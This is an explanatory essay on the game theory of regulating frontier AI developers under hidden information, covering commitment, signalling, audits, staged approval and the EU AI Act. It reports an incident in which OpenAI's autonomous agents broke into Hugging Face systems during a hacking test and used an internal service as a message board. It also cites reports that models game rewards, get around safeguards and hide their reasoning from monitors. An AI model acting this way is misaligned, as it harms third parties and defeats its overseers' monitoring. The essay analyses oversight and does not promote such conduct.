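# Regulators and AI firms under hidden information: who moves first, who can commit, and how to audit

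## What the firm knows and the regulator does not

A regulator works under hidden information when the firm it oversees knows something relevant to the regulator's decision that the regulator does not. Electric utilities know their costs better than the commissions that set their prices, and taxpayers know their incomes better than the tax office, so economists had worked out much of the theory before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. In AI, the informed party is a firm, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops frontier systems, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable in existence at the time. The regulator is any public body with the power to allow or restrict what the firm builds. The firm has trained the system, tested it and watched its own staff use it, while the regulator has mostly what the firm chose to publish.

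In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the economist Roland Fryer writes that regulators face the same difficulty with AI developers, police departments and hospitals. They often cannot observe the true costs, motives or daily conduct of the organizations they regulate, and those organizations know this and act on it. Because they act on it, the subject belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

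### Basic terms

Hidden information is something the firm knows and the regulator does not, such as a failed safety test that stays in the firm's files. It differs from hidden action, which is something the firm does that the regulator cannot observe, such as skipping the test to save a week. Real cases often involve both, since a firm that quietly skimps on safeguards then has a system that is less safe than it looks.

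Game theorists model hidden information by giving the firm a type, a fact that chance determines and only the firm sees. The type might be whether a new model will write working malware for anyone who asks. The regulator starts with a prior, the probability it gives each type before seeing any evidence. If three in ten comparable models had turned out dangerous, 0.3 would be a reasonable prior probability that the next one is dangerous.

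The order of moves also matters. The leader acts first, and the follower sees the move and responds. A regulator leads if it publishes a testing standard before firms start training, but follows if it decides whether to restrict a model after a firm releases it. Moving first often helps only a player who can stick to the move. This requires commitment, the ability to bind oneself now to a later action that one might then prefer not to take. A regulator that threatens to block every untested model has commitment if it would block even a popular one that millions of users are waiting for.

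In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others', and players revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) wherever the rule applies. Suppose every firm calls its model safe and the regulator ignores such statements. This is an equilibrium, because no firm gains by saying something else and the regulator loses nothing by ignoring them. It is also a pooling outcome, meaning that firms of different types act alike and the regulator learns nothing from their behavior. In a separating outcome, firms of different types act differently, which reveals their types. For example, if only firms with safe models would accept a year of outside testing before release, accepting reveals that a firm's model is safe.

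### What outsiders cannot see

A firm can use a model internally without ever releasing it, which researchers call internal deployment. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared how four sets of rules treat this practice: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that regulators have no reliable way of their own to tell which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Regulators can learn about a released model from user complaints, outside researchers, journalists and competitors, but they have no such sources for an internal one. An internal model may also be riskier than its released counterpart. Kwon and Casper point to "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and to internal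 systems with permission to change experimental code or launch training runs.

Regulators have trouble establishing jurisdiction over these systems. According to Kwon and Casper, a regulator may demand information only once a system falls under its jurisdiction, but jurisdiction depends on facts about computing power, capabilities and use that the regulator cannot demand until then. Under the federal bill, officials could ask for a firm's code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but only if they already knew which firm to ask. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the European Act's coverage of internal deployment as an open question. Kwon and Casper lean towards the view that the Act covers most models in operational use, because it counts a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that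 system into service.

The regulator also does not know how far a firm's internal models are ahead of its released ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in November that both firms have unreleased models far more powerful than any the public can use, and that people inside the firms are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and outsiders have little to check it against beyond the results that the firms choose to show, such as mathematical proofs. If the firms do keep their future frontier models internal, regulators will see least of the most capable systems.

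Test results are only partly hidden, because firms publish many of them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, listed what outsiders would still need, including whether the firm has tried to make a model fool its monitors, how the model scores on tests for misalignment (the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A firm may withhold stress test results because they would reveal weak points to attackers, or because they would embarrass the firm. Outsiders cannot tell which motive applies, so a firm with poor safeguards can cite security just as a firm with good ones would.

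Even where the law requires firms to report to the state, as in California and New York, they only have to submit confidential summaries of internal risk, not the underlying data. Charnock and colleagues concede that a firm could understate its risks where nobody can check. They think the incentive to do so is weak because a written report stays on file and may later prove false, but this reasoning applies only to falsehoods that someone eventually discovers.

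Training methods are trade secrets, and Kwon and Casper accept that firms have legitimate reasons to guard them. These methods also directly affect how dangerous a model is. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Mills describes how more capable models also get better at gaming those rewards, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Two models with the same published scores may therefore have earned them in quite different ways, and only the firm has the training record.

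The true cost of safeguards may be the hardest of these facts for a regulator to learn. Kwon and Casper list some of the measures needed for a highly capable internal model, including development environments cut off from the internet, hardware that prevents theft of the weights, and monitoring of insiders. All of them require upfront spending and slow the work down. When OpenAI (2026) announced stricter controls on its research infrastructure in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, it said they came "at the cost of research velocity" but gave no figure. A regulator deciding whether to require such controls of every firm needs that figure, and every firm that would have to comply has a reason to overstate it.

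### What the firm does not know either

OpenAI introduced those controls after an incident that shows AI firms can lack important information too. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company admitted in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was a commercial model with its protections bypassed or one that anybody could download.

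The break-in at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and for a week afterwards OpenAI did not know what its own system had done. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the company's side of the chronology. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity during a test of its models' hacking ability, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents (models that act over many steps with software tools) had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the break-in, and the match pointed to OpenAI. The company said so publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to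 The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

A team inside OpenAI noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On 27 June another alert led responders to the hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. No outsider could have observed that decision, which makes it a hidden action in the strict sense. In early July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal software service. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* highlights the report's statement that the leaders handling the outage did not know agents had been using the service as a message board.

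Most of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The matching credentials are better evidence because OpenAI and Hugging Face identified them separately. The Record pointed out that the companies at first described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI's later technical report includes the malicious dataset that Hugging Face had described.

A truthful statement from OpenAI's leadership on 17 July would have cleared the company. Penalties for lying don't uncover what the leaders themselves don't know, so somebody has to go through the logs. The model that did most of the work was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a regulator who examined only products intended for the market would have missed it.

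There is some reason to expect this to continue. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it to the people and programs that monitor them. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. That an outsider could find them in three weeks suggests that the firm's own knowledge of its safeguards is incomplete.

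### The running example

The example below carries through all the later sections. Its numbers are convenient and make no claim to describe a real system.

A firm has finished a frontier AI system that is dangerous with probability 0.3 and otherwise safe. The firm knows whether the system is dangerous, but the regulator knows only the probability and must either allow the system or block it.

| Type of system | Prior | Regulator allows | Regulator blocks |
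|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.7 | society +10, firm 10 | society 0, firm 0 |
| Dangerous | 0.3 | society −40, firm 10 | society 0, firm 0 |

The regulator cares about society's payoff, which already includes whatever weight the firm's profit deserves. The firm earns 10 from a dangerous system just as it does from a safe one, because the harm falls on other people. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022) hold the milder view, in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, that AI firms do not bear the full consequences of the risks they create and so tend to play down the long-term ones. In the example, the firm bears none of the harm. In practice, lawsuits and lost reputation return some of it to the firm, and if a dangerous release cost the firm more than 10, it would withhold the system even without a regulator.

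Let b be the probability of danger that the regulator believes in when it decides. Allowing the system then yields, on average,

10 × (1 − b) − 40 × b = 10 − 50b,

and blocking yields 0. The regulator therefore allows the system only if b is at most 0.2. (At exactly 0.2 it is indifferent, and the convention here is that it allows.) The cut-off depends only on the ratio of gain to harm: it is 10 / (10 + 40), and with a harm of 400 in place of 40 it would fall to about 0.024.

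With no information beyond the prior, b is 0.3. Allowing the system would yield 10 − 15 = −5, so the regulator blocks it and society gets 0. If the regulator could learn the type perfectly, without expense or delay, it would allow the safe system and block the dangerous one, for an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The information is therefore worth 7 in this example, and society should give up no more than that, in money or delay, to get it.

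At this prior, the regulator keeps dangerous systems off the market with or without information. The entire loss of 7 comes from safe systems that it blocks because it cannot tell them from dangerous ones, so a firm with a safe system has a strong interest in proving that it is safe. With a prior of 0.1, the regulator allows every system, gets 10 − 5 = 5, and loses only through the dangerous systems it lets in. Perfect information would then yield 9, a gain of 4. For any prior p, the value of perfect information is the smaller of 40p and 10(1 − p). It peaks at 8 when p is 0.2, where the regulator is indifferent between allowing and blocking.

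Asking the firm does not help the regulator. If one statement gave a better chance of approval than another, both types of firm would make it, since both earn 10 from approval. In equilibrium, then, every statement that firms make leads to the same chance of approval. If that chance were positive, the regulator would have to believe after each statement that the probability of danger was at most 0.2. But by Bayes' rule, its beliefs must average to the prior of 0.3. So the regulator always blocks, whatever the firm says, and society's payoff stays at 0.

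The analysis so far assumes that the firm knows its own type, and the events of July 2026 show how that assumption can fail. Suppose instead that the firm has only its internal tests, which flag 80 percent of dangerous systems and never flag a safe one. The probability that a system is safe and tests clean is 0.7, and the probability that it is dangerous and tests clean is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. After a clean result the chance of danger is therefore 0.06 / 0.76, or about 0.08, so the regulator would allow the system. A regulator who could read all the firm's files would then achieve 7 − 0.06 × 40 = 4.6 instead of 7. If the tests caught fewer than 5 in 12 dangerous systems, reading the files would be worth nothing, because the chance of danger would exceed 0.2 even after a clean result. The later sections assume that the firm knows its type unless they say otherwise, and their results are optimistic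 to that extent.

The example also simplifies blocking. A blocked system in the table is kept out of use altogether, so it earns nothing and harms nobody. In practice, a firm that may not release a system can often still use it internally, profit from it and expose others to it. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would allow this, because its ban applies only to deployment, which it defines as giving access outside the developer's custody.

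### Who moves first, what promises show, what to check

Zhang and colleagues built one of the early game models of AI governance, in which either the regulator or the firm leads and the other follows. The leader chooses the action that serves it best given how the follower will respond, and in such a game it does at least as well as it would if both sides moved at once. They let firms lead in ordinary civilian uses, where a bad product recommendation does little harm and governments are bad at predicting how the technology will develop. The regulator leads in safety-critical and military uses, and for any system above a set capability threshold, which would presumably include every frontier system.

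Their model has no hidden types, however, so the regulator knows the firm's objectives and can work out its response in advance. When the firm knows something the regulator does not, the firm's move may reveal information, and a regulator who has already made a final decision cannot use it. In the running example, a regulator who must decide first blocks the system and gets 0, while one who decides after a fully revealing move by the firm gets 7, minus any harm that occurs in the meantime. Which side should move first is therefore an open question again for frontier systems.

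Firms also pledge to pause training if a test goes badly, or to let outside evaluators in. If a firm with a dangerous system can make such a pledge as easily as a firm with a safe one, the regulator learns no more about the system from the pledge than from the firm's claim that the system is safe.

The regulator can also pay for an audit, in which it or a third party checks what a firm has claimed. It then has to decide whether to check the finished system, the firm's test records, or logs of events that the firm's own staff have not yet noticed, as in July 2026.

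## What a regulator gains by moving after the firm

A regulator who moves after the firm may be able to infer what the firm knows from how it acts. A firm that has found its system dangerous has reason to behave differently from one whose system is safe. It might launch to fewer users, buy more insurance or lobby harder for protection from lawsuits. A regulator who sees this behavior, and can still allow or block the system, can respond to each kind of firm separately instead of applying a uniform rule to all of them. In the running example, the best uniform rule yields 0 and a fully informed response yields 7.

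This argument assumes that the regulator sees what the firm does, but regulators often don't see internal deployment. It also assumes that the regulator can still change the outcome. Once a firm has published a model's weights, the regulator has nothing left to block, and some harm is irreversible. The weakest assumption is that firms with safe systems act differently from firms with dangerous ones, because firms know the regulator is watching when they choose how to act.

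### Why a watched firm may hide its type

Suppose the firm must file a launch plan, and the regulator decides after reading it. A narrow launch earns the firm 10 with either type of system, as before. A broad launch earns it 12 with a safe system but only 8 with a dangerous one, because accidents drive customers away. Society's payoffs stay the same. If nobody acted on the plan, the firm would choose a broad launch with a safe system and a narrow launch with a dangerous one, so its plan would reveal which type it has.

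But once the regulator blocks narrow launches, a firm with a dangerous system would rather file for a broad launch and earn 8 than for a narrow one and earn nothing. Both types of firm then file the same plan, so the probability that the system is dangerous is 0.3 again, and the regulator blocks the plan. No equilibrium gives society more than 0, because a firm with a dangerous system never files a plan that the regulator is sure to block if another plan has some chance of approval.

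If accidents harmed the firm so much that it lost 2 by launching a dangerous system broadly, it would no longer gain by copying a safe firm. The regulator could then infer the firm's type from its plan and would get the full 7. A regulator can therefore learn from the firm's behavior only if a dangerous firm would lose more by copying a safe one than it would gain from approval, and approval of a frontier system may be worth a great deal.

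Traces are better evidence when the firm did not leave them for the regulator to find. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents left on an outside service in July 2026 were informative partly because nobody had put them there to influence an investigator. If a regulator announced that it would judge firms by their launch plans or insurance, firms would start choosing these with the regulator in mind.

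### Timing when nothing is hidden

A regulator can benefit from moving second even if it has nothing to learn about the firm's type. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) compares an enforcer who commits to a level of investigation with one who waits for the offense and then decides how hard to investigate. Earlier work on inspection had dismissed the possibility of the enforcer moving second, arguing that an offender cannot credibly commit to breaking the law. Leshem and Tabbach reply that the offender doesn't need to commit, because it has already acted by the time the enforcer decides, as a company has once it spills oil.

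In their model the offender chooses how serious an offense to commit, q, and the enforcer chooses the probability of catching him, p. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the enforcer catches him, he loses his gain and pays a sanction in proportion to the offense. Catching him also repairs some or all of the harm, which gives the enforcer a reason to investigate after the fact. More enforcement leads the offender to offend less, so for him the two activities are strategic substitutes. A worse offense leads the enforcer to investigate more, so for her they are strategic complements. One of their numerical examples gives these results:

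| Who moves first | Offense (q) | Chance of detection (p) | Enforcer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| Enforcer | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Offender | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.4 |

The enforcer's loss is the remaining harm plus the cost of enforcement. If she moves first, she deters more of the offense but spends more on enforcement than the remaining offense warrants. If she moves second, the offender restrains himself because a larger offense would draw a more intensive investigation, and she can match her effort to what he did.

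A simpler version of the model gives an exact cut-off. An offense of size q, where q = 1 is a full offense, brings the offender a gain of qG if not caught and a sanction of qS if caught. It does qH of harm to the enforcer, but catching the offender repairs all of it. Catching the offender with probability p costs the enforcer p². The offender gains from offending only if (1 − p)G exceeds pS, which means p must be below g = G / (G + S). An enforcer who moves first sets p at g, which stops all offending, and loses g².

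An enforcer who follows investigates until the extra cost equals the extra harm repaired, which gives p = qH / 2. Anticipating this, the offender chooses q = g / H, and she responds with p = g / 2. Her loss is then

g² / 4 + (1 − g / 2) × g = g − g² / 4.

The regulator loses g² by leading and g − g²/4 by following, so leading is better when g is below 0.8, or equivalently when the sanction exceeds a quarter of the gain. With a gain of 10 and a sanction of 2, she loses 0.69 by leading and 0.66 by following. With a sanction of 10, she loses 0.25 by leading and 0.44 by following. When sanctions are weak, following is better because deterring the offense in advance takes a lot of enforcement, while an offender who moves first still fears losing his whole gain.

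When the cost of enforcement rises slowly, the result reverses and the enforcer does better to commit in advance. An enforcer who moves second would investigate intensely above some level of offense and hardly at all below it, so the offender could stay just under that level and largely escape investigation.

The cost of examining frontier systems probably rises steeply because few specialists can do the work, and this favors moving second. But the model also assumes that catching an offender takes away the offender's gain and repairs at least part of the harm. Withdrawing an AI system that helps with fraud stops it from assisting further fraud, but nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once a user has them.

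### What hidden information adds

Hidden information gives a player a further reason to wait. In *Endogenous Timing in a Game with Incomplete Information* (Albaek, 1992), two players each have private information and choose both what to do and when. A player who waits can respond to what the other actually did, whereas one who moves at the same time can respond only to an average of what the other's possible types would do. Waiting therefore helps unless all types act alike. Albaek finds that in equilibrium the players are never certain to move at the same time, but either can lead, so hidden information does not determine who goes first.

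In Albaek's model, the follower cares about what the leader does, not about the leader's type. A regulator does care about the firm's type, because two identical launches can do very different amounts of harm. George Mailath's *Endogenous Sequencing of Firm Decisions* (1993) studies a similar problem with two competing producers, one of which knows more about demand. The informed producer can set its output first or wait and choose at the same time as its rival. It wants the rival to think demand is low, so that the rival produces less. Only one outcome survives Mailath's test for implausible beliefs, and in that outcome the informed producer moves first whatever it knows about demand.

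The informed producer may lose a lot by moving first. Matsuno (2024), in *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage*, finds that when its output is public, it produces less to signal that demand is low, and earns less than its rival. When it can conceal its output, it discloses it only if demand is low. Mailath's result that the informed side always reveals its information therefore does not extend to every similar setting.

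For AI, the informed producer's loss suggests that a firm with a safe system may have to spend more on visible caution than safety requires, because a firm with a less safe system could easily copy modest caution. Matsuno's model also has outcomes in which all types act alike, but they depend on implausible beliefs that a standard test rules out. In the launch-plan example, both types act alike simply because they both want approval and copying is easy.

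A regulator can also design the firm's first move to learn from it. *The informational value of environmental taxes* (Ambec and Coria, 2021) considers a factory that knows its cost of cutting pollution and a regulator who does not. The factory pays a tax on its emissions and must also meet a standard that sets a minimum cut. If its costs are low, it cuts more than the minimum to save tax, stopping when cutting the next unit would cost as much as the tax on it. The regulator can then work out the factory's cost from the size of the cut. A factory with high costs cuts only the required minimum, which reveals much less.

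A regulator might begin with a loose standard to learn more about factories' costs. Suppose a cut of q units costs the factory c × q² / 2, where c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. The tax is 6 per unit, and society gains 8 per unit cut. If the regulator looks only one year ahead, the best standard is 5, and factories with c below 1.2 cut more than it requires. Under a standard of 4, all factories with c below 1.5 do so, and the regulator learns the exact costs of half the possible factories instead of a fifth. The looser standard costs society about 0.31 in the first year. In each later year society gains about 0.28, because the regulator can set the ideal standard for every factory whose cost it has learned and a better-informed one for the rest. Ambec and Coria prove that the regulator in their model always starts below the one-year optimum and tightens later.

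The calculation assumes that the factory does not look ahead. A factory with c = 1.2 saves 0.6 in the first year by exceeding the standard of 4, but it then faces a standard of about 6.7 instead of 4.6, which costs it about 1.6 in every later year. A factory that looks ahead may therefore prefer to do the minimum, which economists call the ratchet effect. In Ambec and Coria's model, some low-cost factories still reveal their low costs, provided they do not care too much about the future, and a higher tax makes this more likely.

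Some field evidence comes from Sweden, which taxes nitrogen oxides nationally while local authorities set a standard for each boiler. Ambec and Coria compared 516 taxed boilers with 223 untaxed ones over 1980–2012. Authorities revised 60 percent of the standards for taxed boilers and 41 percent of those for untaxed ones. The first revision was about 14 milligrams per megajoule stricter for taxed boilers, roughly 40 percent more than for untaxed ones, but across all revisions the tax made no clear difference to strictness. The tax applied to larger boilers, which authorities may have had other reasons to revisit, so the evidence fits the theory but doesn't establish that regulators were learning from the tax.

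AI firms also know better than regulators what safeguards cost. A regulator could begin with a modest rule on monitoring internal models and watch which firms do more because customers or insurers want it. But a firm would hold back if it expected the regulator to make its extra effort the new minimum. A loose first rule may also lead to far more harm from dangerous AI systems than it did from boilers.

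### Fixing the response in advance

A regulator that can commit in advance to a response for each act the firm might choose can do at least as well as one that moves second. The regulator that moves second also has a strategy that specifies a response to each act, and a regulator with commitment could publish that same strategy before the firm moves. The firm would then face the same consequences for each act, so it would make the same choice, assuming it breaks ties the same way in both cases. The regulator could also publish a different rule if that led to a better outcome.

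In the version of the launch-plan example where copying loses money, a regulator who moves second allows broad launches and blocks narrow ones. A rule published a year earlier that did the same would also yield 7. The uniform rule yields 0 because it doesn't depend on what the firm does, not because it is published early.

Commitment can also achieve things that no follower could. In Leshem and Tabbach's model, an enforcer could promise to investigate every offense and spend nothing if there was no offense. If the offender believed her, he would comply, and she would lose nothing. But she would not want to keep this promise after a trivial offense, because a full investigation would cost far more than the harm it repaired. Leshem and Tabbach set the option aside because such a promise is costly to establish and unlikely to be credible. In Ambec and Coria's model, more factories would reveal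 their costs if the regulator could promise leniency to those that did. Once it knew a factory's cost, though, it would be tempted to impose the ideal standard.

Moving second therefore helps a regulator only when it cannot write a suitable contingent rule or cannot convince firms that it will enforce one. Both problems are likely in AI. A rule can only list behavior that somebody has thought of, and few people drafting one in 2025 would have included agents that use an internal software service as a message board. Firms may also doubt that a regulator would withdraw a model that hospitals and banks depend on. When firms do believe the rules, a regulator can do even better by offering a menu of options from which each type of firm chooses a different one.

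### Discretion in Gujarat's inspections

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that compared inspectors' discretion with a uniform approach. Among nearly a thousand industrial plants, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random but still chose its other inspections itself.

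Doubling the number of inspections made treated plants comply only slightly more often and did not significantly reduce their average emissions. The random visits also found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results and estimated that the regulator concentrated heavily on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants could expect less than one visit a year, while the worst might get ten. They also estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

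The experiment directly measured how little the random visits achieved, but the threefold difference comes from the fitted model and depends on its assumptions about how the regulator chose plants and how plants responded. The experiment also did not compare discretion with a written rule that used the same information. If inspectors relied on information that a rule could include, such as past test results, such a rule might have done equally well. Discretion has a clear advantage only if they relied on things that are hard to write down, like the look of a chimney or a manager's reputation.

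Gujarat's regulator also had signs of pollution to guide its inspections and many plants to choose from. An AI regulator oversees a handful of frontier firms and gets few outside signals about their internal models, so it would gain less from discretion over which firm to visit. It might still gain from choosing which models or records to examine.

### Trials and staged approval

A regulator can also act more than once, first to limit the danger and later to use what it has learned. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare three ways of doing this for a product whose effects become clear only gradually. Under liability, the firm pays for harm. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority can order the product off the market. Under authorization regulation, the authority also decides whether the product can launch. In their model, the firm earns the same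 from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw.

Liability and withdrawal orders can take a product off the market at the same point but affect testing before launch differently. Liability reduces what the firm expects to earn, which gives it less reason to pay for tests. Under a withdrawal rule, the firm keeps its full earnings until the order comes. If testing is cheap, it tests for longer before launching to reduce the risk of an early withdrawal.

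The best combination of liability and cut-offs for approval and withdrawal depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If that benefit is small, Henry and colleagues find that the authority should set both cut-offs at their ideal levels and use liability to discourage excessive testing of poor prospects. If it is large, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, they recommend lenient cut-offs and no liability.

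Everyone in this model sees the same test results, so the model deals with shared uncertainty rather than hidden information. It applies well to risks that firms themselves do not yet understand, as when OpenAI did not understand what its agents had done in July 2026, but poorly to a firm that conceals bad results.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), the developer of an AI system is more optimistic about its risks than society is, and the regulator cannot observe the developer's beliefs. Making the developer pay for realized harm works only if the developer and society hold the same beliefs, since an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too much. A tax on expected harm could correct for the difference, but the regulator would need to know the developer's beliefs to set it, and the developer could lower its tax by feigning pessimism.

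Guerreiro and colleagues propose a scheme that avoids this problem. The regulator first permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it approves or withdraws the system based on the results. In their model this achieves the best outcome for society, and the regulator never needs to know what the developer believes. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real case of limited deployment to learn about risks, although Anthropic chose that restriction itself.

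In the running example, suppose that a trial with 5 percent of users reveals the type, and that benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users. The trial then has an expected payoff of 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25. The regulator can get 7 afterwards, for a total of 6.75, compared with 0 from blocking every system. But if a single user could cause the full harm of 40, the trial's expected payoff would be 0.35 − 12 = −11.65, and the regulator would do better to block the system without a trial.

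The scheme also depends on the model's assumption that trial results are public. The regulator can then judge the results for itself, so the developer's beliefs don't matter. If the developer collects the data and can leave out the worst incidents, it again has information the regulator lacks. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

### Setting a rule early and checking it late

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes three stages at which a regulator can apply a rule or check compliance: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. A ban on certain training data applies at the first stage, a requirement that the finished model pass a stress test applies at the second, and a penalty for bad results applies at the third. The regulator can check compliance at the same stage as the rule or later. For instance, it might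 look into how a firm chose its model only after something has gone wrong.

The paper's example is a lender that uses an algorithm to decide who gets credit. The lender always prefers a risky algorithm. The regulator prefers the risky one in good times and a conservative one in bad times. With probability 1/4, the training data show for certain that bad times are coming. Otherwise, good times follow with probability 2/3. If the regulator does nothing, the lender always picks the risky algorithm and the regulator's payoff is 2. A severe penalty for bad results makes the lender always choose the conservative algorithm. The regulator's payoff is still 2, but the lender's expected profit falls from 4 to 2.5.

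Inspecting the algorithm before deployment does better. The regulator can require the conservative algorithm only when the data indicate bad times, for a payoff of 2.75 minus the cost of the inspection. If the regulator instead inspects only after a bad result, and punishes the lender when its choice was wrong given the data, the lender makes the same choices. The regulator then pays for an inspection only a quarter of the time. A milder penalty for bad results would also work with these numbers, but Gillis and colleagues point out that it can fail if good times remain possible when the data indicate bad times.

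The regulator in this example commits to its whole policy in advance, including when it will inspect. It keeps the advantage of setting the rule first and also gains, as a follower does, from inspecting after the firm has acted. The saving comes from inspecting only after a bad result, when some harm has already happened. That harm matters more with a dangerous AI system than with a bad loan.

The European Union combines early rules with later checks for general-purpose AI models. Firms have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and require a firm to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

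In Gillis and colleagues' terms, the duty to test the most capable models and reduce their risks applies largely between training and deployment. Firms must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or of knowing that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model before release. But firms don't need its approval to release a model, and most checking is likely to happen afterwards. The Commission may evaluate a model when the firm's documents are insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. This resembles the policy of inspecting only after a bad sign, except that a warning can come before any harm.

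The Act gives the Commission these powers without binding it to use them in any particular case. The Commission is therefore partly a follower with discretion, and firms must guess how it will respond. The size of the fines may strengthen the case for this arrangement. In the simple version of Leshem and Tabbach's model, following is better when the sanction is less than a quarter of the gain from the offense. A fine of 3 percent of annual turnover is below that level if breaking the rules earns the firm more than 12 percent of its annual turnover. The comparison is rough because the model's offender also forfeits the gain when caught, while a fine under the Act doesn't by itself take away what the firm earned.

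## What a regulator loses by waiting

A regulator who lets the firm act first can learn from what the firm does, but waiting has three disadvantages. A dangerous system may do harm before the regulator withdraws it. Firms may hide how cheaply they could comply, because a regulator who finds out will demand more of them. Firms may also choose not to invest in safety if a later rule could take away the return.

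### Harm before withdrawal

In the running example, suppose the regulator allows every system and withdraws a dangerous one once its type comes to light. Let H be the harm that a dangerous system has done by then. A safe system yields 10 with probability 0.7, and a dangerous one costs H with probability 0.3, so waiting yields

7 − 0.3H.

Blocking yields 0, so waiting is better only while H, the harm done before the regulator acts, is below 7 / 0.3, or about 23.3. Since the full harm is 40, the regulator must act before about 58 percent of it has happened. If the full harm were 400, the limit would still be 23.3, so the regulator would have to act before about 6 percent of it had happened.

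The limit also depends on the prior probability that a system is dangerous. If that probability is 0.5, the limit falls to 10. If it is 0.1, the regulator would allow every system even if it could never withdraw one, so the power to withdraw helps, however late it comes.

H depends largely on how the firm releases the system. With hosted access, the model runs on computers the firm controls and customers reach it over the internet, so the firm can switch it off for everyone at once. If the firm publishes the model's weights, anyone can download and run a copy, and ordering the firm to withdraw the model doesn't remove those copies. H is then close to 40 however quickly the regulator reacts, and waiting yields 7 − 12 = −5, the same as allowing the system for good. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers examine the model, which may reveal a danger sooner, but by then the regulator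 can do little about it.

Hosted access keeps H low only if somebody notices the danger and the firm still has sole control of the model. If a thief copies the weights, the effect is the same as publication. A firm that hosts a model before publishing its weights gives the regulator time to learn. If a dangerous system causes harm of 5 while hosted and the regulator then stops publication, the expected payoff is 7 − 1.5 = 5.5.

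Harm can also begin before any release, as it did at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI reported that incident to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, but only after the harm was done. A rule on how firms isolate internal tests might have prevented the harm, but only if it had applied before the test began.

Withdrawing approval may be costly too. American and European authorities approved Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, and the US Federal Trade Commission challenged it in court six years later. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) open *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* with this case. In their model, nobody knows whether an activity is good for society until a firm undertakes it. They find that a regulator should block the activity in advance only if the regulator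 expects it to do more harm than good and undoing it would cost more than a certain amount.

In the running example, suppose the danger comes to light a quarter of the way through the system's life, when a dangerous system has done 10 of its 40 in harm, and that customers lose k if the system is withdrawn. Waiting then yields 7 − 0.3 × (10 + k), or 4 − 0.3k, which is positive only if k is below 13.3. Once the system is in use, however, the regulator compares k with the remaining harm of 30. If k is 20, it will withdraw a dangerous system, but it should not have allowed the release.

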